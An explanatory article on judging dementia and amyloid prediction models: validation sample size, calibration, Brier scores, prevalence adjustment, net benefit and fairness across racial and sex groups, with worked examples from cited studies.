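Whether a validation study is large enough depends on how many people have the outcome, such as developing dementia, not on the total size of the cohort. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably 200 of each, because smaller numbers give imprecise estimates. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 in a test with 100 people, 20 of whom develop dementia, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 by a standard approximation, a range from mediocre to excellent. With 500 people, 100 of whom develop dementia, the interval narrows to about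 0.75 to 0.85. In more recent methods, researchers choose the precision they want and calculate the numbers needed for the particular model, which can be well above 100.

Both tests of the Amsterdam model were large enough by the rule of thumb. MEMENTO had 130 cases of dementia and AIBL had 112, so chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain the Australian result. The Cambridge team's test in Singapore had 58 cases within three years.

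### Is one external test enough?

Some methodologists argue that searching for an externally validated model is misguided, because no model works everywhere. Scanners, patients and referral habits differ between hospitals and change over time, so a hospital in Leeds can learn little from a successful test in France. On this view, each hospital should test the model on its own patients and repeat the test regularly.

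The Amsterdam model would have looked like a success if Honey and colleagues had tested it only in MEMENTO, and useless if they had tested it only in AIBL. Neither result would have depended on the model alone, so calling a model "externally validated" means very little without saying where it was tested.

But local testing is hard for models that predict progression to dementia, which are the kind developers like best. If patients with MCI progress at the rate seen in MEMENTO, a hospital would need to follow about 600 of them for three years to observe 100 cases of dementia. Few memory clinics could do that, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Models that predict a patient's current condition, such as whether amyloid is present, are far easier to check. A hospital that already orders amyloid PET scans can compare the results with a model's predictions within months.

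A local test may also reveal a problem that the hospital cannot fix. Honey and colleagues suggest that their model may need "further calibration" for people from the general population. Recalibration can correct risks that are too high or too low overall, but it normally leaves the order of the patients unchanged. A C-index of 0.55 means the model ranks patients little better than chance, so it would need new weights or new inputs.

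Hospitals need external tests run by people who didn't develop the model, preferably at several sites that differ from one another. Without them, a hospital could waste years on a model that doesn't work for its kind of patient. Each hospital should then check the model on its own patients before its doctors start using it. Once doctors have seen the model's forecasts, their diagnoses may begin to follow those forecasts, and high agreement between doctor and model is no longer evidence that either is right.

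## Can the model's probabilities be trusted?

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% chance of having amyloid do have it. A doctor who orders a scan above a certain level of risk and a patient deciding how long to keep working both depend on calibration as well as on the AUC. Mdluli and colleagues found that developers rarely check calibration.

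### Two models with the same AUC

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 36 of whom have amyloid. Two hypothetical models sort them into the same three groups but assign different probabilities to the groups.

| Group | Patients | With amyloid | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10% | 40% |
| Middle | 40 | 16 (40%) | 40% | 70% |
| High | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80% | 95% |

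The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Models A and B rank them identically, so both have an AUC of 0.80. But Model A's probabilities are exactly right, while Model B gives a 40% chance of amyloid to people whose real chance is 10%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give a more extreme example from ovarian cancer. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would seem to need major surgery.

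A model with a slightly better AUC can therefore be worse to use. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British calculators of heart disease risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The first had an AUC of 0.771 and the second had an AUC of 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The second would have selected 206, because it overestimated risk.

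### How researchers measure calibration

The simplest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted probability with the share of people who have the condition. Model A's average is 36%, which matches the share at the clinic, while Model B's is 63%.

The calibration intercept measures the same error on the scale of log-odds. Odds are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. To find the intercept, researchers add one constant to the log-odds of every prediction and choose the constant that best fits the outcomes. The ideal value is 0. A positive intercept means the predictions were too low, and a negative one means they were too high. For example, an intercept of +0.93 multiplies all the odds by about 2.5, so people with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 72%.

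The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme: high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low. If the slope is 0.5 and there is no other error, the true odds are the square root of the predicted odds. A prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) should then be 75% (3 to 1), and a prediction of 10% should be 25%. The usual cause is overfitting, in which the model learns random quirks of its training data. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough.

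In *CogStrat*, Jiménez-Huete, Ulloa Bravo and colleagues (2026) predicted cognitive impairment in healthy ADNI volunteers. Their model with age, education and two cognitive scores had a good slope of 0.94. The version that also included the blood marker p-tau217 had a poor slope of 0.52, probably because fewer people had blood data rather than because of the protein itself. The team sensibly left this version out of the five calculators it put online.

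Those calculators give each user a five-year risk, but the team reported only the C-index from its external test. In that test, 23 of the 287 people developed impairment, which would have been too few to judge calibration well.

A calibration curve is the most complete check because it plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability over the whole range. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The curve can bend well away from the diagonal even when the calibration intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel out.

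Many papers plot a few groups of patients instead of a smooth curve, which can hide serious errors. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, demonstrate this with a model for death after a heart attack. When they divided patients into ten equal groups, nine had predicted risks below 20%, and the tenth averaged about 40%. The model was least accurate at predictions above that level, where the plot had no grouped points.

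Calibration curves also need a lot of data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A small study can therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated, or hide poor calibration.

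### What the Brier score mixes together

Some papers report a Brier score and treat it as a measure of calibration. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for people with the condition and 0 for people without it, so lower scores are better. If a model predicts an 80% chance of amyloid, the squared difference is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for someone who has amyloid and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 for someone who doesn't.

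*Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from predicting the prevalence for every patient, which is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230 in the invented clinic. Discrimination lowers both models' scores by 0.066. Model A has no miscalibration, so its score is 0.164. Miscalibration adds 0.077 to Model B's score, making it 0.241. This is worse than the 0.230 a doctor would get by ignoring Model B and giving all 100 patients a 36% chance of amyloid.

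A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it doesn't show which is responsible for a good or bad result. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns that a miscalibrated model with good discrimination can get a better (lower) score than a better calibrated model with average discrimination. The score also depends on prevalence. A model that assigns every patient a probability equal to the prevalence scores 0.25 in a clinic where half the patients have the condition, but 0.09 in one where a tenth do. A score of 0.10 is therefore very good in the first clinic, but in the second it is worse than assigning everyone the prevalence.

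### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Prevalence affects yes-or-no results too. Suppose a blood test for amyloid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. According to Parankusham, Vanderlip and colleagues (2026), in *A Two‐Stage Plasma Biomarker Algorithm Reduces Amyloid PET Use*, this is the minimum that the Alzheimer's Association recommends for a blood test used in place of PET. Its positive predictive value is:

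PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table gives the results for 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |

The test detects the same share of people with amyloid in every row. The PPV falls because lower prevalence means fewer true positives and more false positives. At 10% prevalence, only half of the positive results are correct, even with a test good enough to replace PET. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls, so such a test may be more useful in general practice for ruling amyloid out than for ruling it in.

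The calculation is shorter with odds. A positive result on this test is nine times as common in people with amyloid as in people without it (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of amyloid by nine. Prior odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) become 9 to 4 (69%).

A clinic can use either method to adapt published predictive values, such as those for the forecasting software BrainSee, to its own prevalence.

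### Correcting a probability for a new clinic

A similar calculation can correct a model's probabilities when the prevalence changes:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the new prevalence ÷ odds of the old prevalence)

Suppose a model trained on data in which 50% of people had amyloid gives a patient a 0.70 probability of having it. The odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33. In a clinic where 20% of patients have amyloid, the prevalence odds are 0.25 instead of 1, so the corrected odds are 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58. The corrected probability is 0.58 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.37, which means the patient is less likely than not to have amyloid.

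The old prevalence has to be the one the model learned from, which may differ from the real prevalence in the training data. Developers often weight the data so that the groups with and without the condition count equally, and a model trained this way behaves as if the prevalence were 50%.

The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. People with amyloid must have the same distribution of blood values, scan results and memory scores in both places, and so must people without it. A different case mix or blood test kit can break this assumption, and no calculation based on prevalence alone will detect it. For example, if the blood test's specificity fell from 90% to 80%, its PPV at 20% prevalence would fall from 69% to 53%.

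### Blood-based models in a second cohort

Parankusham and colleagues provide a good test with their model GRAD, which predicts amyloid PET results from p-tau217 and, when the answer is unclear, from further blood markers, age and the *APOE* gene. They trained it on 145 people with MCI or dementia in ADNI, then applied it without refitting to 1,644 people with normal cognition from A4, a trial of an anti-amyloid drug, and its companion study LEARN.

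GRAD's AUC fell only from 0.915 in ADNI to 0.879 in the new data, where its calibration slope was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1. But its predicted probabilities were too low on average. The calibration intercept was +0.93, and the average predicted probability was 57.5%, while 69.6% of people had amyloid. The Brier score rose from 0.108 to 0.145. Compared with assigning everyone the prevalence as their probability, GRAD reduced the score by 55% in ADNI but by only 31% in the new data.

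The change in prevalence explains about half of this error. Amyloid was present in 58.6% of the ADNI group, and an increase to 69.6% alone should produce an intercept of about +0.48. This group also differed from ADNI in that its participants had no symptoms and its laboratories used another p-tau217 test. Many participants also lacked some of the extra blood markers, so the team filled the gaps with typical ADNI values. This may have made the predictions for these participants too low, since 87.1% of them had amyloid, compared with 55.7% of those with complete data.

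GRAD would also be harder for an ordinary clinic to set up than "without refitting" suggests. To make different laboratory tests comparable, the team rescaled most blood markers against cognitively healthy people without amyloid in each cohort, using PET results from the same cohort on which it was testing the model. When it rescaled against the whole cohort instead, GRAD still ranked people well, but its accuracy at the fixed cutoff fell. To trust the probabilities, a clinic would need its own reference group or a laboratory that had one.

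Zandi (2026) reports a similar pattern in *Pairwise External Validation of Plasma Biomarker–Based Machine Learning Models*. Zandi trained models on 885 people in ADNI and tested them on 822 in A4, then did the reverse. The best model trained on ADNI had an AUC of 0.871 in A4, with a calibration slope of 0.99 and an intercept of +0.957. In the other direction, the AUC was 0.894, the slope 0.84 and the intercept −0.911.

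The negative predictive value (NPV) fell from 83.1% within ADNI to 64.4% in A4, so more than a third of the people the model classified as negative had amyloid. Much of this fall came from the rise in amyloid prevalence from 46.5% to 61.8%. The published figures imply a sensitivity of about 69% and a specificity of about 92% in A4, which would have given an NPV of about 77% at ADNI's prevalence. The remaining six points must have another cause, such as a cutoff that no longer suited the blood values.

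Zandi's study deserves less weight than the one by Parankusham and colleagues because it comes from a minor publisher and contains mistakes that a careful reviewer should have caught. Zandi interprets the positive intercept as a sign that the probabilities were too high, when it means they were too low, and describes A4 as a low-prevalence group although most of its participants had amyloid. The numbers are plausible and close to GRAD's, but both studies used ADNI and A4, so their agreement is not evidence about other populations.

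### Forecasts from the ABIDE model

Calibration held up better in a model that forecasts dementia. In *Revising the ABIDE MCI to dementia prediction model*, van der Veere, van Harten and colleagues (2026) updated an existing model, ABIDE, for newer spinal fluid tests. ABIDE uses amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, hippocampal volume, age, sex and MMSE score. The team had data on 2,413 people with MCI from seven cohorts in Europe and the United States, 1,034 of whom developed dementia.

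The researchers tested the model by leaving out one cohort at a time, treating two small American cohorts as one. The C-index was 0.70. To check calibration, they divided people into four groups by predicted risk and compared the share predicted to develop dementia over time with the share who did. The two largely agreed, except that the model slightly overestimated risk in the lowest-risk group.

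Among the 998 people with amyloid, the C-index was only 0.63, but predictions and outcomes agreed in all four risk groups. A model can be calibrated without separating people well. For example, a model that gave everyone the average risk would be calibrated on average and have a C-index of 0.5. Van der Veere and colleagues argue that most people with MCI and amyloid will progress, so doctors can use ABIDE to estimate when. The predicted median time to dementia was 7.4 years in the lowest-risk group with amyloid and 4.0, 2.8 and 2.0 years in the successively higher-risk groups.

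These estimates are less useful to an individual than they look. The average error in the predicted time was 2.5 years for people with amyloid, about as long as the predicted time in the two highest-risk groups. Half of the participants were followed for 2.1 years or less, so the 7.4-year figure depends on a minority with much longer follow-up.

The evidence for good calibration is also fairly coarse. The middle two groups each covered about a third of the participants, so they could hide the kind of error that Riley and colleagues found in the heart attack model. The main paper gives no intercept or slope. The team also excluded ADNI participants with "early" MCI because they progress about as slowly as people with normal cognition. This made the cohorts more alike, but memory clinics also see such patients, and ABIDE might well overestimate their risk.

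### Recalibration and how much data it needs

A hospital can often repair a miscalibrated model with data from its own patients. The smallest repair changes only the intercept, which moves all the predictions up or down. Logistic recalibration changes both the intercept and the slope. Isotonic regression adjusts the predictions with a curve that can take almost any shape as long as it never falls. Refitting is the most extensive repair because it re-estimates the weight of every input.

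More flexible repairs need more patients and can make the predictions worse when the sample is small. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested this in simulations, where the researcher knows every patient's true risk. It compared standard regression with large neural networks already trained on millions of artificial tables.

In one scenario where 10% of patients had the condition, a network that based its predictions on 500 patients' data had an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Logistic recalibration on 100 local patients increased the error to 3.5 points, presumably because only about ten of those patients had the condition. With 500 local patients, recalibration greatly improved bad models but made little difference to those that were already decent. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes.

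Recalibrating a good model slightly increased its error, even with data from 500 patients. The increase was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points for most models trained on 3,000 people from the same population. Hospitals should therefore check a model for miscalibration before deciding whether to recalibrate it.

Ebrahim also used four real clinical datasets. None of the models stayed calibrated when the rate of the condition changed, but recalibrating them on 500 local patients largely fixed this. The datasets did not concern Alzheimer's disease, and in the main simulations at most 30% of patients had the condition. A memory clinic where half the patients have amyloid might need fewer than 500 patients, but with 100, its estimate of prevalence alone would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and estimating a calibration slope would add more uncertainty.

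To recalibrate a model like GRAD, a clinic would also have to scan some patients whom doctors would not normally send for PET. If it used only patients with unclear blood results, it would be correcting the model for the wrong group.

### Uncertain zones

Developers can also let a model leave a case unclassified when its probability falls in the middle. GRAD, the model by Parankusham and colleagues, does this twice. It first calculates a probability from p-tau217 alone, and classifies people below 25% as amyloid-negative and those above 75% as amyloid-positive. Everyone in between goes to a second stage, which gives a new probability. People for whom this is between 40% and 60% need a PET scan.

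In A4 and LEARN, 630 of the 1,644 people entered the second stage. GRAD classified 56.2% of them correctly and 19.5% wrongly, and referred 24.3% for PET. With the same 40–60% zone, p-tau217 alone classified 41.4% correctly and 22.7% wrongly, and referred 35.9%. The extra markers reduced both errors and PET referrals, but about one in four of the people GRAD classified at this stage were still misclassified.

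All three percentages matter, because a model can improve its accuracy by leaving difficult cases unclassified. Parankusham and colleagues compared GRAD with the blood marker p-tau181 in 256 of these people. P-tau181 was right for 59.8% and wrong for 40.2%, with no referrals. GRAD was right for 58.6%, wrong for 21.9% and referred 19.5% for a scan. GRAD gave no more correct answers than p-tau181, but many of the people it referred would otherwise have received a wrong answer.

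The boundaries of an uncertain zone are probabilities, so they work only if the model is calibrated. In the new cohort, a predicted probability of 25% from GRAD corresponded to a real one of about 45%. If the first stage had the same calibration error as the whole model, people just below its lower cutoff had almost an even chance of having amyloid, yet GRAD classified them as negative without further tests. The results fit this explanation. Among people whom the first stage classified as negative, 91.9% were truly negative in ADNI but only 70.1% in A4 and LEARN, where about 122 of the 408 had amyloid.

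Parankusham and colleagues emphasise that 90.7% of the new cohort received an answer without PET. Based on their figures, roughly 18% of those answers were wrong. They estimate that testing would cost $725 per person, compared with $3,000 if everyone were scanned, but this excludes the cost of wrong answers. They recommend GRAD for deciding who needs a scan, not as a replacement for PET.

### Is the model worth using to order a scan?

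A clinic needs to know whether the model leads to better decisions than a simple rule, such as scanning everyone. Net benefit measures this by putting correct and incorrect decisions on one scale.

The calculation starts with a threshold, the probability at which a scan becomes worthwhile. Suppose a clinic would accept four unnecessary scans to find one person with amyloid. The balance tips at one person with amyloid in five, so the threshold *t* is 20%. Each unnecessary scan then counts a quarter as much as a correct one, which is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = 0.20 ÷ 0.80. The formula for *n* patients is:

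net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

In the invented clinic, patients in Model A's middle and high groups get a scan because their probabilities exceed 20%. Of these 60 scans, 32 find amyloid and 28 do not, so the net benefit is 0.32 − 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.25. Scanning all 100 patients finds all 36 people with amyloid but includes 64 unnecessary scans, so its net benefit is 0.36 − 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20.

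Per 100 patients, Model A misses four people with amyloid but avoids 36 unnecessary scans. If missing one person is as bad as doing four unnecessary scans, avoiding 36 scans makes up for missing nine people, so the net benefit is equivalent to finding five more people with amyloid. Model B has the same AUC as Model A, but it gives everyone at least a 40% chance of having amyloid, so a clinic that followed it would scan everyone and gain nothing over having no model.

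If scans are scarce, the clinic may set a much higher threshold, such as 60%. Each unnecessary scan then counts one and a half times as much as a correct one.

| Strategy | Net benefit at 20% threshold | Net benefit at 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Scan everyone | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Scan no one | 0 | 0 |

Using Model B is now worse than scanning no one. People in the middle group still get scans because the model estimates their chance of amyloid at 70%, when it is really 40%.

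Miscalibration matters most near the risk threshold at which doctors would change their decision. Riley and colleagues examined a heart attack model that was badly wrong at high risks, but doctors would treat a patient with a 40% risk of death much like one with a 60% risk. The model could still be useful because it was accurate between 5% and 10%, where a decision might change.

Researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of thresholds, called a decision curve, because clinics and patients weigh false positives and false negatives differently. In A4, Zandi's ADNI-trained model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone as positive over most of the relevant range, despite a calibration intercept of almost +1. Jiménez-Huete and colleagues also found a benefit at most thresholds, but their curves are probably too favourable because they come from ADNI, where the models were built.

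The threshold for ordering a scan is a judgement about what happens afterwards, so it depends partly on the dispute over anti-amyloid drugs. If a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 40% chance of having amyloid, two doctors who disagree about the drugs could make different decisions about whether to order the scan.

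## Does the model work for all groups of patients?

A model that is accurate and well calibrated on average can still be much worse for some patients. In *Algorithmic Fairness of Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer Disease Progression*, Yuan, Linn and Hubbard (2023) studied 1,730 ADNI participants, 92% of whom were White. If a model found 90% of the White people with Alzheimer's disease in such a cohort but only 60% of the others with the disease, its overall sensitivity would still be about 88%. The gap shows up only if developers report results for each group separately.

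### Why performance differs

The obvious reason a model might work less well for some groups is who was recruited for its training data. ADNI's volunteers are mostly non-Hispanic White, with more schooling than average and few other illnesses, according to *Plasma p-tau217 as a two-cutoff approach to improve tau-PET screening*. A model trained on them has few examples of how the disease looks in other people.

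A lopsided training set can also lead a model to use race or sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) showed that image-recognition networks can tell from an MRI scan whether a person is male or female, and Black or White, which people can rarely do by eye. The team then trained networks on data in which Alzheimer's disease was much more common in one sex, and tested them on data with the opposite pattern. Performance dropped, most of all for people with Alzheimer's. The drop was smaller for race, but the ADNI data included only 85 Black people, too few to skew the training set as strongly. Real training sets are rarely this lopsided, so the experiment shows that shortcuts can happen, but not how common they are.

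Cognitive test scores partly reflect schooling. Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, report averages for people with normal cognition at US research centres. White participants had 16.6 years of education and scored 29.0 out of 30 on the MMSE, while Hispanic participants had 14.0 years and scored 27.9. A fixed cutoff therefore puts healthy Hispanic people closer to a diagnosis, and taking the test in a second language would presumably add to the problem. Developers seldom report results by education or language. Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that different socioeconomic measures may lead to different conclusions about whether a dementia model is biased.

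Models also learn from medical records in which some groups are underdiagnosed more than others. Cohort studies suggest that Black Americans are almost twice as likely as White Americans to have Alzheimer's disease, but they are only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis recorded in claims to Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and a similar pattern in the records of 97,403 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

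| Group | Prevalence expected from cohort studies | Prevalence in UCLA records | Recorded share of expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Black | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because hospital patients are not a random sample of the population. But a model trained on these records would learn to classify undiagnosed patients as healthy, and it would make that mistake most often with Black and Hispanic patients.

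A diagnosis may also mean different things in different groups. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 and Incident Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* followed older women for up to 25 years. The blood marker p-tau217 improved predictions of dementia about equally in Black and White women. It predicted MCI less well in Black women, so the researchers questioned whether MCI is the same construct in both groups.

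Other illnesses can change the measurements a model uses. *Mitigating the Associations of Kidney Dysfunction With Blood Biomarkers of Alzheimer Disease* (Janelidze, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) studied 473 people and found higher p-tau217 in those with chronic kidney disease. This rise can occur without any amyloid in the brain, so a group with more kidney disease will have more false positives even if the test works identically in everyone with healthy kidneys. The mix of brain diseases also varies between groups. For example, men have a higher risk of vascular disease, which can shrink the brain in ways that may cause errors in a model trained on pure Alzheimer's disease.

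### What equal performance means

Researchers compare groups in several ways:

- Equal sensitivity, or "equal opportunity", means that the model finds the same share of affected people in every group.
- "Equalised odds" requires equal specificity as well.
- Equal predictive values mean the same PPV and NPV in every group.
- Calibration within groups means that the probabilities are right in each group, not just on average.

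Some researchers also check whether the model flags the same share of people in each group. Yuan and colleagues point out that equal shares may be undesirable if the disease really is more common in one group.

These standards conflict when prevalence differs between the groups. Suppose 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B have amyloid. The table shows 1,000 people from each group, with two versions of a blood test for Group B.

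| | Group A | Group B, same specificity | Group B, same PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with amyloid | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| True positives | 450 | 270 | 270 |
| False positives | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| PPV | 90% | 79% | 90% |

To make a positive result as reliable in Group B as in Group A, the test would have to produce only 30 false positives there instead of 70, so its specificity would no longer be equal. The general rule follows from the definitions:

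1 − specificity = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so if two groups have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value but different prevalence, their specificity must differ. The exception is a test with no false positives, but its negative predictive value would still differ between the groups unless it also detected every case.

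Even a perfectly calibrated model can have different sensitivity in different groups. Model A in the previous section was perfectly calibrated, with 40 patients at 10% risk, 40 at 40% and 20 at 80%. If a clinic scans only the patients at 80% risk, it finds 16 of the 36 people with amyloid, a sensitivity of 44%. Suppose the model is also perfectly calibrated in a second group of 100 patients, with 70 at 10% risk, 20 at 40% and 10 at 80%. The clinic would then find 8 of the 23 people with amyloid, a sensitivity of 35%.

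A developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for the model's purpose. If the model is only used to choose who gets a confirming scan, unequal sensitivity is the worse problem. If its result replaces the scan, unequal PPV matters at least as much.

### How many patients a subgroup result needs

If a model flags all 3 affected patients in a group, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%. The lower limit is the true sensitivity at which the model would flag all three only 2.5% of the time (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.025). The lower limit rises to 69% if the model flags 10 out of 10, and to 88% if it flags 30 out of 30.

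If sensitivity is around 85%, a study needs about 50 affected people in a group to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 200 to estimate it to within 5. Comparing groups takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% in one group to 80% in another, researchers need about 200 affected people in each group, and for a fall from 90% to 85% they need almost 700 in each. Estimating and comparing specificity requires similar numbers of people without the condition.

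Few Alzheimer's studies come close to including enough patients from each group to answer this question. Yuan and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict which ADNI participants would get worse. For progression from MCI to Alzheimer's dementia, sensitivity was 24 to 48 percentage points lower in Hispanic participants than in non-Hispanic ones, and 12 to 28 points lower in Black participants than in White ones. These gaps are alarming but uncertain, because only 10 Hispanic and 7 Black participants progressed. The team divided the participants into ten test sets, so at least three contained no Black participant who progressed. One of the Black–White gaps was 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 51.6.

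The paper's results show that the models predict progression too rarely for Black participants with MCI, but its discussion says they predict it too often. Sensitivity can be measured only in people who progress, and about a quarter of these participants did (7 of 29), so estimating it to within five percentage points would take roughly 800 Black people with MCI.

More recent studies have the same difficulty. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), the share of missed cases differed by at most 9.2 percentage points across seven groups in ADNI, and calibration slopes were also fairly similar, from 1.14 to 1.31. The paper reports no significant disparity because the confidence intervals overlap. But several racial groups had fewer than 30 people, which makes their intervals so wide that they would overlap even if the model worked badly for one of those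 groups.

### Men and women

In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), Petersen, Feragen and colleagues varied the proportion of men and women in the training data and found no clear advantage for the sex in the majority.

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, trained a network on equal numbers of men and women of similar ages. They used 432 people from ADNI, 126 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. The network still did better for women:

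| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 71% |
| Specificity | 91% | 87% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The team reports very small p-values for these differences, but it treated its 50 training runs as independent even though they used largely the same patients. With 63 affected women and 63 affected men, the 13-point gap in sensitivity has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. The gap in AUC is harder to attribute to chance.

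Dementia scores were similar in both sexes, so more severe disease in women probably doesn't explain the difference. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that Alzheimer's disease varies more among men than among women, that more of the men also had vascular disease, or that healthy men had more hidden Alzheimer's pathology. The last two would make the labels less reliable for men, and a larger sample would not fix that.

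Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022), in *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*, are more optimistic. Their first network had an AUC of 0.924 for Alzheimer's disease but did significantly worse in men and in people over 80. After they prepared the data and tuned the network more carefully, its AUC was the same and the differences were no longer significant. This is decent evidence that sloppy training causes some of the gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps disappear, because the researchers had only five test results per group to compare. They also acknowledge that careful training can't remove a bias that comes from some groups being misdiagnosed more often than others.

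### Race and ethnicity in brain scans

The study by Wang and colleagues is less informative about race. Black people made up only 8.8% of the Alzheimer's data, and even the first, carelessly trained network showed no significant racial difference.

Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They selected 142 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 142 healthy people from each of three groups at US research centres, matched for age and sex. Their model used the volumes of 144 brain regions. The table shows the share of people with dementia whom the model missed. Two of the figures for White people were calculated from the gaps the paper reports.

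| Training | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants only | 17.9% | 34.1% | 35.7% |
| All three groups | 11.5% | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| All three groups, with RegAlign | 10.3% | 14.7% | 11.1% |

Training on all three groups reduced missed cases in every group, but the model still missed Black patients more than twice as often as White patients. RegAlign, the team's own method, removed most of this difference. It gives extra weight to difficult cases and uses a small number of diagnosed patients from each underrepresented group to align the model's predictions across groups.

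These p-values also come from repeated runs on the same people. By a rough calculation with 142 patients per group, the Black–White gap of 18.5 points has a margin of error of about nine points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The cause is less clear, because the reference standard was a clinical diagnosis. In the wider research-centre data, Black and Hispanic people with dementia scored about three points lower on the MMSE than White people with dementia, so they don't seem to have had milder disease. But if schooling or language lowered their scores, doctors may have diagnosed dementia in some people whose brains had shrunk very little. A model that uses only the scan would then be marked wrong for not detecting dementia in people who should not have had the diagnosis. Amyloid scans or autopsies could show whether the model missed real disease or the diagnoses were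 wrong.

Some papers on newer systems report small differences between patient groups. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), AUCs for dementia and three other conditions at a New York hospital system were mostly similar by age, sex and race, and the main differences were between makes of scanner. *AD-CARE* (2026) also reports fairly similar results by race and age for a system built on a language model. Even when AUCs are similar, a single cutoff can give two groups quite different sensitivities.

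### Blood tests

Cousins, Korecka and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of plasma p‐tau217/Aβ42, p‐tau217, and Aβ42/Aβ40 biomarkers by race*, set cutoffs for several blood tests in 289 people at the University of Pennsylvania, 80 of them Black. They then applied the cutoffs to 741 White and 105 Black people in ADNI. The best test was the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42, a form of amyloid. It left 16% of each group unclassified, and its results for the rest were:

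| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 72% |
| Specificity | 89% | 95% |
| PPV | 88% | 88% |
| NPV | 94% | 88% |

Black participants had fewer false positives and more false negatives than White participants. The paper concludes that performance was comparable across race because the total number of errors did not differ significantly, but that total hides the difference in the type of error. Low sensitivity also had less effect on overall accuracy for Black participants, because only 34% of them had amyloid, compared with 47% of White participants. A positive result was as reliable for Black participants as for White participants, but the model was much more likely to miss amyloid in Black participants who had it.

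Based on the published percentages, the test detected amyloid in 21 of the 29 Black participants who had it (72%). The exact confidence interval is about 53% to 87%, which excludes the 94% for White participants, so chance is not a good explanation for the difference.

However, the cause may be that the test is weaker at the earliest stage of the disease, rather than race itself. Of the 27 false negatives in the whole cohort, 24 were in people with normal cognition, and two thirds of the Black participants had normal cognition, compared with 53% of the White participants. Only 35 Black participants had MCI, so the study provides little evidence about Black patients who come to a clinic with memory problems.

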